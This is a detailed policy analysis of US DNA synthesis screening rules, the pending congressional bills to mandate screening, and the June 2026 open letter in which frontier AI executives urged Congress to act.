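# Where frontier AI developers stand on mandatory DNA synthesis screening in the United States

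## How DNA orders are screened and what US rules require today

A machine builds synthetic DNA chemically from a sequence of letters in a computer file. Biologists use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, and many order it online from providers, the companies that make custom DNA or RNA. Because the same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus, some providers have used synthesis screening since the early 2000s. They compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is legitimate.

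No US law requires all providers to screen DNA orders. Federal policy applies only through research funding, so it doesn't cover buyers who receive none. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for a screening mandate, which would bind every provider regardless of who the customer is or who funds the research. FAI, one of the letter's organizers, lists the signing companies in its statement *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

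### From order to delivery

To order DNA, a researcher uploads its sequence as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each nucleotide (the chemical unit of DNA), and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address. The provider makes the molecule and ships it.

Before a provider makes an order, software searches it for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended a method called "best match", which *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes in detail. The software compares the order with GenBank, the public sequence database of the National Institutes of Health, and finds the closest match for each stretch. If that match is from a regulated pathogen or toxin, and no unregulated organism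 matches equally well, the provider has to follow up. The software also translates the DNA into protein, because the harm a gene can do often comes from the protein it encodes. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so each of the two strands has three possible readings, and the software compares all six translations with a protein database.

Free tools can make this comparison for thousands of base pairs a second, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours a mandate. Deciding what should count as dangerous is harder. A National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease, so screening has relied on lists of regulated organisms. These lists also cover harmless genes. In September 2024 the White House Office of Science and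 Technology Policy (OSTP, 2024) let providers exempt sequences that come from a regulated agent but pose no known risk. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that AI tools for designing sequences could quickly make the lists obsolete.

Under the 2024 federal framework, providers check every customer's identity, but they verify legitimacy, meaning a sound reason to have the material, only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Staff look at publication records, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists, and may ask what the DNA is for. These checks account for most of the cost of screening. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, with equal or better accuracy.

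Under the industry's own protocol, a human expert reviews each flagged order and accepts it, accepts it subject to more questions about the customer, or rejects it. If the provider still has doubts after asking those questions, HHS guidance advises it to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Companies find it hard to decide whether to report a customer because they depend on their customers' trust and hold their unpublished designs. Epstein and colleagues describe the balance between confidentiality and reporting as still unsettled after twenty years.

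Benchtop synthesizers fall outside this procedure because they make DNA in the user's own laboratory, where no outside provider sees the order. Any check has to happen when the manufacturer sells the machine or inside the machine itself. HHS recommended both in 2023. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by its preparedness office, ASPR, states that manufacturers should verify their customers and identify sequences of concern before synthesis starts. Several commenters on the draft guidance objected that a manufacturer would have to track each machine throughout its life, and that the guidance did not explain how. IFP wrote in June 2026 that nobody was working full-time on securing these machines.

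### The material chokepoint

A material chokepoint is a physical supply that a weapon maker needs and few sellers control, so checks on those sellers can stop misuse. Mehta and Hopkins place the chokepoint for biology at the step where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material. A federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended in 2006, before the current concern about AI, that the government focus on this step.

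IFP makes the fullest case for screening DNA orders. The institute and its research partners compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none of them as promising. IFP argues that nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen passes through synthetic DNA, whereas restricting one kind of laboratory animal, for example, would affect only a narrow class of threats. A DNA order can also indicate the buyer's intent in a way that an order for petri dishes does not. The market is also small, with about 200 companies worldwide selling gene-length DNA. A quarter of them are in the United States, a third in China and 11 percent in the European Union.

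Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, point to this chokepoint because their own products may weaken the other barriers to making a pathogen, which are knowledge and practical skill. When HHS issued its 2010 guidance, some experts doubted that cheap DNA had raised the danger much, because novices still lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that can't be written down in a manual. AI puts that argument in doubt. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, signed the June 2026 letter and said that AI now outperforms many PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory skills. Answering such questions is still some way from doing the work, but the argument for screening requires only that AI spread some of the know-how. Protection would then depend more on controlling access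 to physical materials, which a language model cannot supply.

The case for screening has limits. IFP knows of no instance in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, and it gives this as one reason many providers see little risk in their work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that screening is necessary but considers it one measure among many. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on the journal *Science*, reports that she would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. Her objection is about how much screening can achieve, and it gives no reason to exempt some providers.

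### Voluntary screening and the test orders

US law has long restricted certain pathogens without requiring anyone to check DNA orders. The select agent regulations control the possession and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, including some complete viral genomes, and export rules cover some genetic material sent abroad. In 2004 Congress made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. A provider could break these laws by selling restricted genetic material.

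Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered 78 of the smallpox genome's roughly 185,000 base pairs under an invented company name and had the fragment sent to a house in London. The reporter had taken scientific advice to keep it as harmless as possible. The story showed that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all, and it gave the industry a strong reason to organize before governments acted.

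An early consortium relied on volunteers and lapsed. On 19 November 2009 five companies (DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which still sets the industry's common protocol. Members agreed to screen every gene order and customer, to refuse and report suspicious orders, and to keep records for eight years. A 2017 revision added a shared database of regulated pathogens and a commitment to supply those pathogens' sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. HHS issued guidance in 2010, also voluntary, that covered double-stranded DNA, and in 2023 extended it to all synthetic DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more.

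Voluntary screening looks much better in reports of provider practice than in test orders. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was pervasive. Mehta and Hopkins found that in 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a Senate committee about an FBI-approved trial in which Esvelt's team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six shipped them, although the buyer had no ties to influenza research. Esvelt (2024) stressed in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that neither the team nor the companies broke any law.

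The figure of 36 out of 38 counts shipments, so it does not distinguish providers that never checked the order from those that checked it and decided to ship. Some may have done the latter, since Esvelt says that providers do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorized people but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. IFP reports that its own staff received a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office in 2025 without being asked any questions. It acknowledges that experts have argued hotly over the method of such studies, but says that several non-public studies involving industry and government support the overall finding that screening across the industry is inadequate. Outside readers cannot examine those studies. Still, only two refusals in 38 suggest a weakness in the voluntary system itself, not just in individual providers, however many of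 the shipments a better method would excuse.

### Research money as the lever

The 2006 advisory board had also proposed tying federal funding to the use of compliant sellers. The Venter Institute's 2015 report backed the same idea, on the grounds that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of US customers for double-stranded DNA. California adopted a version in 2022 with a law requiring its state university system to write guidance on buying from providers with safeguards. The federal government acted only after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which listed the misuse of synthetic DNA among the risks to manage.

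Under that order, OSTP published the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. It required scientists with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed its rules, but it did not bind those companies directly. The rules included screening orders, verifying who bought sequences of concern, reporting suspect purchases and keeping records for at least three years. They initially required screening for sequences of concern in windows of 200 nucleotides. Under the framework, the window was to narrow to 50 nucleotides. Changes to that standard were due on 13 October 2026, according to the compliance guide of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

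Verification was the weak part. A provider qualified by self-attestation, meaning that a person with authority signed a statement that the company complied and renewed it each January. Biden's order had directed two agencies to develop ways to check these statements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, was to produce specifications and methods for assessing conformity, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests. Neither agency had delivered by the time the administration changed.

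The funding condition was to take effect on 26 April 2025, after a grace period. By then President Trump had withdrawn Biden's AI order, which put the framework's standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The order went further than its predecessor, calling for stronger enforcement and, in Mehta and Hopkins's reading, consideration of requirements for buyers without federal funding. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, and the AI executives signed their letter during this delay.

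### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. It still applies through research funding, but it replaces self-attestation with outside verification. Recipients of federal life sciences money, and anyone they pass it on to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the requirements for certification. A supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screening system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

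NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. Commenters asked HHS to maintain such a list in 2010, but HHS declined. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve.

The new policy also tightens control of benchtop machines. The 2024 framework dealt with their sale, while the new policy requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. 王 reports that Gronvall criticizes the requirement for applying only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for machines already in laboratories but does not require them to.

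The penalties fall on grant recipients. The policy links compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong motive to monitor their own purchasing. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027 if NIST, whose duties depend on available funds, can do its part in time.

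Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. That fairly describes the change in what providers had to prove, though the 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal grants on paper. The November 2026 change concerned verification and penalties. The range of buyers covered stayed much the same, and privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. Its text expresses the hope that implementation "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this.

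How much this gap matters depends on how providers respond. A provider that serves both university and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, and US federal funding can influence screening even abroad. IFP spoke with a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers are among the largest buyers of synthetic DNA, and a provider that sells only to private customers gains nothing from certification and saves money by skipping it. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards.

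Screening by only some providers may also reduce risk by less than their market share suggests. IFP modelled the effect with an outside biosecurity expert and found that raising the share of providers that screen from 10 to 20 percent changed almost nothing, that the benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50 to 60 percent, and that about 80 percent was a sensible target. These thresholds depend on assumptions about attackers' behaviour that nobody can test directly, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Nobody has published a count of the providers the November policy will bring in.

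A later administration can also rewrite the policy, as this one rewrote the 2024 framework. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, into one law that covers every provider selling to US customers.

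## The bills that would make screening mandatory

S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, the two bills NTI wants Congress to merge, follow a 2023 attempt. A separate bill on voluntary standards, H.R. 3029, passed the House in July 2026. None of the four bills has become law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent rules.

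### Four bills and how far they got

The U.S. Senate's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023) would have put screening under public health law by amending section 351A of the Public Health Service Act, the statute behind the select agent regulations. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would have assessed the costs and benefits of different screening protocols and required gene synthesis providers and equipment makers to adopt suitable ones. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the House version on 18 July 2023, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version a day later. ProPublica's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act*, a tracker page for the House version, lists its last action as a referral to a health subcommittee on 21 July 2023. Neither version got out of committee, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

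S. 3741, introduced on 29 January 2026 by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, would move responsibility for screening to the Department of Commerce. Under the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to issue binding regulations, and the department's standards institute, NIST, would develop the technical standards. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government works out a wider biosecurity strategy, and it would give the White House science office 90 days to assess current oversight and plan improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) notes that President Trump's May 2025 order had requested legislation. In April 2026, the bill's page on the science policy news service FYI, *Biosecurity Modernization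 and Innovation Act of 2026*, showed one cosponsor and no action since introduction.

Of these bills, H.R. 3029 has advanced the furthest. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced it in April 2025. The House passed it on 20 July 2026 under suspension of the rules, a quick procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It went to the Senate the next day, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

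August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, introduced the newest bill, H.R. 10197, with Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, on 31 August 2026. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The notice in the Congressional Record (2026) gives its purpose as improving "the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce". That wording suggests a law based on Congress's power over commerce, which can cover sellers regardless of who funds their buyers. The notice contains none of the bill's operative clauses, so it doesn't show who would have to screen, what records they would have to keep or what the penalties would be.

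Any bill that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. NTI therefore aims for a merged law early in the next Congress. The merger would involve two committees, since S. 3741 is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and H.R. 10197 is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

### What the texts require

The 2023 bill and S. 3741 would both mandate screening, but they differ on who checks what and how the government would enforce it. H.R. 3029 has no mandate.

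| | Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) | S. 3741 (January 2026) | H.R. 3029 (as the House passed it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must screen | Makers of DNA or RNA for US customers, US distributors, and makers of synthesis equipment | Companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to persons in the United States, and makers and resellers of synthesis equipment sold there | Nobody |
| What they check | Orders above a minimum length, for possible misuse; no express customer check | Orders, against a federal list of sequences of concern; customers' identity and legitimacy | No required check |
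| Records | No express duty | No express duty | No duty |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Makers must adopt screening protocols | Makers and sellers have the same duties as providers | No specific provision |
| Audits and test orders | HHS verifies providers; no express test orders | Audits, with adversarial tests at random intervals | NIST develops best practices for assessing conformity |
| Penalties | Loss or suspension of federal research funding, on top of existing law | Civil suits, with damages up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization | None |
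| Exemptions | Short primers, some in-house and intermediate products, and any class of provider that HHS exempts | No customer check for clearly harmless products; faster review for established institutions | None needed |
| Agency in charge | HHS | Commerce, with NIST | NIST, as a standards body |
| Latest stage | In committee in July 2023; lapsed | In Senate committee | Passed the House on 20 July 2026; sent to the Senate |

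Neither mandate bill sets a minimum length in nucleotides for screening. The 2023 bill sets its threshold at the shortest product for which a check gives enough information to judge potential misuse unambiguously. S. 3741 has no length threshold and instead ties the screening duty to a list of sequences that the Secretary of Commerce would draw up with other agencies, industry experts and academics. Members of the public could propose additions, and the government could add a sequence provisionally through an expedited procedure. The Secretary would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

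S. 3741 is stricter about customers than the 2023 bill. It would require providers to verify a customer's identity and legitimacy, while the 2023 bill mentions only protocols "to detect misuse" and lets HHS decide whether those include checking the buyer. The 2023 bill is clearer about distributors. It names companies that distribute synthetic DNA in the United States, while S. 3741 covers a person who "synthesizes and sells" it, which may leave out resellers that don't synthesize DNA themselves. S. 3741 does name resellers of equipment.

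S. 3741 has no record-keeping clause, which affects how to interpret support for either bill. The title of the June 2026 letter calls for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening, and the November 2026 policy requires certified suppliers to keep records. The audits under S. 3741 must establish whether a provider screened its orders and customers properly, which would be hard without records, so the Department of Commerce could probably require them in its regulations. The department would then decide how long providers must keep them.

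Both bills also require recipients of federal funds to buy only from compliant sellers. In S. 3741, this requirement is separate from the general duty on sellers and doesn't limit it. The bill's civil penalties apply to breaches of the screening and customer-verification rules, so a grant recipient who bought from a noncompliant seller would break the purchasing rule but wouldn't be liable for those penalties.

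The penalty clause of the 2023 bill appears to contain a drafting error. It withdraws research funding for violations of subparagraph (E), which covers fee collection, but the purchasing rule for federally funded buyers is in subparagraph (F). Even without the error, losing research funding would have meant little to a commercial provider that had none, so enforcement against such a company would have depended on the penalties already in section 351A.

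### Why support for H.R. 3029 is not support for a mandate

H.R. 3029, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), places duties only on the government, so a provider could ignore the resulting research and best practices without breaking any law. The bill directs NIST to research the accuracy of screening, the security of databases of sequences of concern, and ways to assess whether a screening system works. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on best practices, and report to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting.

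The bill's supporters presented this as an advantage. In the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said that NIST "does not regulate industry" and that the bill would create no new regulatory regime. Salinas called the bill a partnership with industry that would give consumers confidence in American biotechnology, and named Twist Bioscience, a DNA provider in Salinas's district, as one of the companies advancing the field. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

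The research could still help a later mandate. S. 3741 would have NIST test screening protocols and support a system for assessing conformity, and H.R. 3029 would fund much of the same technical work. A company can therefore consistently support both bills. But a company that prefers voluntary standards and opposes a legal duty can also support H.R. 3029, so support for that bill alone doesn't show whether a company favors a mandate.

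### One order under each set of rules

Suppose a start-up with only private investors orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The provider it chooses doesn't screen and sells only to private customers.

Today the provider can make and ship the gene without checking anything, as long as the gene is not covered by the select agent or export rules. The November 2026 policy does not cover the order because the start-up has no federal life sciences funding. If the start-up later won a federal research grant, it would have to switch to a certified supplier once the policy applied, but the provider could keep selling to everyone else as before.

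Under the 2023 bill, HHS would have required the provider to screen the order if the gene was above the minimum length and HHS had not exempted that class of provider. The start-up's private funding would have made no difference. The regulations would have determined whether anyone checked the start-up itself.

Once the Department of Commerce had issued its rules, S. 3741 would require a provider to compare a start-up's order with the federal list and verify who the start-up was and whether it had a legitimate reason to buy. A new company might not qualify for the faster review, which is meant for institutions with a record of legitimacy, such as accredited universities. An exemption would let the provider skip the customer check if the sequence was plainly harmless.

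If the provider shipped the viral gene without either check, a random test order might expose the practice. The provider could then lose its conformity status after a grace period. That loss alone would have little effect, because only buyers with federal funds must avoid non-compliant sellers, and this provider has no such customers. The main deterrent is a civil suit, in which a court could order the provider to stop the violation or award damages of up to $750,000. The start-up would face no penalty for placing the order.

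H.R. 3029 would not change whether the sale is legal, but the provider would have better technical guidance if it decided to start screening.

Whether H.R. 10197 would require screening of an order from a privately funded buyer depends on how the bill defines a provider and what it exempts. NTI presents the bill and S. 3741 as material for a merged law that would cover such buyers, so the order would probably come under some form of screening. NTI's list of what the merged law should contain is a set of recommendations, so it does not reliably show what either bill says.

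### Criticisms of S. 3741

The most consequential optional provision in S. 3741 concerns split orders. A buyer trying to avoid detection can divide a dangerous sequence into pieces and order each from a different provider, so that no single company sees enough to raise an alarm. Detecting this requires comparing orders across companies. The bill requires providers' protocols to include "the ability" to submit information about suspicious orders to a shared mechanism, which the Secretary or an independent organization "may" maintain. Read literally, a provider must be able to report, but the bill does not clearly require it to report or require anyone to run the mechanism.

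*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to close this gap with a central reporting platform and compulsory submissions from all covered providers. This is a good proposal, since a system for detecting split orders works only if most providers use it, and a buyer could send one piece to a company that stayed out. The clause might already allow compulsory submissions, because it describes the mechanism as "facilitating effective split order detection across covered providers", and the Department of Commerce could rely on this purpose to require them in its regulations. But a later department could decide not to, and the wording would support a provider that objected to the requirement.

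The bill also uses "may" in its enforcement clause, which allows the Attorney General to bring a civil action but does not require it. This is a weaker ground for criticism, because laws commonly let prosecutors choose their cases and "shall" would oblige the government to sue over every minor lapse. A more practical concern is that the bill caps damages at $750,000 for an organization without stating whether the cap applies to each unlawful order or to a whole course of conduct. For a large provider, the difference could determine whether the penalty is large enough to matter.

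Two of the bill's cross-references are wrong. The clause on losing conformity status cites itself for the audits and adversarial tests, which are in the subparagraph before it. The enforcement clause cites a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which does not exist. A provider sued for not complying by the end of its grace period could therefore argue that the law never set one, though a court would probably work out what the drafters meant, and the government could still sue directly for a breach of the screening rules. A committee could easily correct both references if it took up the bill.

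A deeper objection in the same forum post is that the bill relies on dangerous sequences resembling known pathogens. AI design tools can produce a sequence that keeps a harmful function but has no close match for screening software to find. S. 3741 does direct NIST to work on this problem, including guidelines for judging novel sequences and research on models that predict what a sequence does. But the provider's legal duty remains tied to the list, so a fully compliant provider could still supply a designed sequence that is not on the list and that the screening protocol does not recognize as a variant. NTI wants NIST to have authority to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, which would measure this weakness before an attacker found it.

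S. 3741 applies to sales to persons in the United States, so its text covers foreign providers with US customers, although a US court might struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets in the country. The forum post suggests placing non-compliant companies on the Entity List, a US register that restricts trade with named foreign firms. The bill does not appear to cover US providers that sell only to customers abroad. NTI recommends that a merged law also cover sales to foreign customers and explicitly mention resellers.

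S. 3741 might also leave providers under two sets of rules. It replaces earlier federal screening guidelines only if they are voluntary. The November 2026 policy binds grant recipients, so it would probably remain in force. A provider with both university and private customers would then have to follow both the policy's certification rules and the new regulations. The bill does not merge such rules, but it requires the White House science office to evaluate, in its assessment, how to consolidate them.

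Some critics worry about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture and gridlock in Congress among the challenges for screening policy, though they also count industry support as one source of the policy's momentum. The worry has some basis, since NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, and those companies already have screening systems.

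ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that the danger is small because many companies compete, cheap screening tools are available, and regulators can fit compliance standards to different business models. It adds that a mandate would add few requirements for companies that serve federally funded researchers, because the May 2025 order already required screening. That last claim was premature in February 2026, nine months before the replacement policy, but it will be true of certified suppliers once the new rules take full effect.

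ARI's point about cheap tools addresses only part of the worry, because customer checks are the most expensive part of screening and a greater burden for a small company without compliance staff. S. 3741 offers some relief through technical assistance, exemptions for harmless products and public submissions on the list. Whether these measures protect new entrants would depend on the regulations, which established providers would also try to influence.

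None of these criticisms justifies leaving private orders unscreened. Even the forum post, which proposes compulsory reporting and trade restrictions, concludes that S. 3741 is worth passing in its current form. The lack of a duty to report split orders is the defect most likely to weaken the law in practice, because better regulations could not guarantee a permanent fix.

### From a mention to a request for money

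A company can praise screening without asking Congress to act. A passing mention is a favourable line in a longer document, such as a safety report that lists screening among useful safeguards against biological weapons. Praise for voluntary standards or for conditions on research grants also counts as a passing mention, because neither measure makes screening a legal requirement for privately funded orders.

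A company supports mandatory screening in principle once it asks for a law that obliges all providers to screen, whether in a policy submission (a written answer to a government request for comment), in testimony or in an open letter. One example is the sentence that the Congressional Research Service quotes from the June 2026 letter, which calls on legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic nucleic acids and for the equipment that makes them, but names no bill. A signatory could still object to a particular bill, for instance to S. 3741 because it lacks a record-keeping rule.

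Endorsement means public support for a named bill. It commits a company to more than general support for screening does, because the bill has a sponsor, penalties and an agency in charge, and members of Congress can cite the company when asking colleagues for votes. Endorsing S. 3741 means supporting a mandate, while endorsing H.R. 3029 means supporting research and voluntary standards.

Lobbying for a bill means contacting lawmakers or officials, directly or through hired lobbyists, to get it passed. US companies disclose this lobbying in quarterly reports, which list bills and issues alongside total spending. Companies don't have to state whether they supported or opposed a bill, and the total isn't broken down by bill. A report that lists S. 3741 therefore shows that the company lobbied on the bill, but it indicates lobbying for the bill only if the company also publicly endorsed it.

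A company can also support screening by asking Congress to fund the agencies that would write the rules, test the providers and pursue violations. S. 3741 authorizes no spending, so a company could endorse the whole bill without addressing how NIST would pay for the tests. A company can offer one form of support without another. One may lobby for a bill without publicly endorsing it, and another may ask for more money for NIST while taking no position on a mandate.

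## The joint letter of June 2026 and the case it makes

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, with senior executives at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, endorsed a screening mandate in an open letter published late on the evening of 3 June 2026. The think tanks IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) organized the letter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes FAI as conservative-leaning and IFP as nonpartisan. GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, reprinted the letter in *Open Letter* (2026) with an introduction that calls screening a rare point of consensus that many people see as "both pro-AI and pro-safety".

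### The argument

The signatories trace the danger to protocols, first published more than two decades ago, for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA. In 2002, as Epstein and colleagues recount, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from its known sequence and short pieces of commercially available DNA, with no live virus to start from. The virus paralysed or killed the mice they injected. Two years later the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening every DNA order, licensing synthesis machines, and creating a clearinghouse to look for related orders at other companies. In 2006 the federal biosecurity advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening, customer vetting and record-keeping. By then, twenty years before the 2026 letter, its main elements had already been proposed.

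The signatories cite AI as a reason to act quickly. They point out that AI outperforms PhD-level virologists on laboratory questions. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and don't claim that AI has already made an attack likely. They base their argument on how fast models are improving, and see a real possibility that lack of knowledge will stop fewer would-be attackers than in the past.

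This modest premise is enough to support the conclusion. If screening costs little and an engineered pandemic could kill millions, a law is worth having even when the probability of an attack is uncertain. Waiting for clear evidence would mean waiting for an attack or a near miss, and a mandate would then take time to write and enforce.

The signatories also maintain that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who ran the influenza test orders and signed the letter, estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide can already assemble a pandemic-capable virus from scratch, according to ARI. If that figure is even roughly right, thousands of people already have the skill but not necessarily the material, and screening is aimed at them whether or not AI adds to their number. Biological attacks are very rare, at 0.02 percent of all historical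 terrorist attacks in a study Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, and a sceptic could raise this as an objection. But a count of attacks gives a pandemic the same weight as a failed poisoning, so it is a poor measure of the harm that screening is meant to prevent.

The letter also describes screening as among the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures. But Jason Gammack, a signatory and chief executive of the DNA provider Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly to operate, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. Both statements can be true, since the letter compares screening with other biosecurity measures and Gammack compares it with not screening.

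The letter says least about the failings of the voluntary system. It notes that many of the largest and most responsible providers already screen and keep records, which implies that others do not. Gammack gives a reason the letter omits, which is that a provider that skips screening may win the order, and sooner or later some company will put the money first. ARI reports an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, but the estimate doesn't cover how well providers screen the rest.

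From these premises the signatories conclude that Congress should act "this session".

### What the signatories ask for and what they leave out

The letter calls for providers to check orders for sequences of concern, verify that customers are legitimate before shipping, and record both the order and the sequence data. It also calls for manufacturers of synthesis machines to make the same checks on sequences and customers. It doesn't specify whether a benchtop synthesizer would itself have to check each job.

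The letter gives record-keeping more attention than its place in the title suggests. The signatories want investigators to be able to trace a threat that got past screening, including one assembled from sequences that would not raise concern individually. The letter goes further than S. 3741 on this point. Records would help mostly after the event, and if an order were split among companies, someone would have to know which companies' files to compare. The signatories also say that awareness of traceability deters misuse, but they give no evidence. It would plausibly deter customers who order under their real names, so its effect depends on how reliably companies check identities.

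The signatories want one national standard instead of a "patchwork of conflicting laws", and to that end they suggest, somewhat oddly, that states consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. They seem to think that state laws written from the same template would not conflict. Mehta and Hopkins list two such bills, one that Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced in New York in January 2025 and Assembly Bill 1864, which Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced in California in February 2026. Gammack credits California for acting but prefers a single federal standard, because buyers could easily route their orders around a patchwork of state laws.

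The letter omits much that a statute would need. The signatories applaud "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming S. 3741 or any other bill. They do not propose an agency to run the system, a minimum sequence length or a retention period for records, and their only guidance on who may see those records is a reference to legitimate biosecurity investigations. They also do not ask for audits or penalties, which Gammack treats as essential, comparing a rule without them to a voluntary guideline with a government label. Nor do they request public money, although someone would have to pay for test orders and inspections.

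The letter also doesn't propose any rule for AI models. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* notes that the letter's central request has nothing to do with AI, and that OpenAI published a separate paper on federal vetting of models the same week. Some critics see the omission as a way of diverting attention from the models. A simpler explanation is that people who disagree about AI regulation could not have signed a letter that took a side on it.

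### Who signed

The signatories from frontier AI developers and the OpenAI Foundation, with the posts that FAI lists for them in June 2026, were:

| Organization | Signatory | Post |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive and co-founder |
| OpenAI | Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer |
| OpenAI | Boaz Barak | Member of technical staff; professor at Harvard |
| OpenAI Foundation | Wojciech Zaremba | Head of AI resilience; co-founder of OpenAI |
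| OpenAI Foundation | Jacob Trefethen | Head of life sciences and curing diseases |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive |
| Google Cloud and Google DeepMind | Pushmeet Kohli | Chief scientist of the former; vice president of the latter |
| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer |
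| Meta | Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer |

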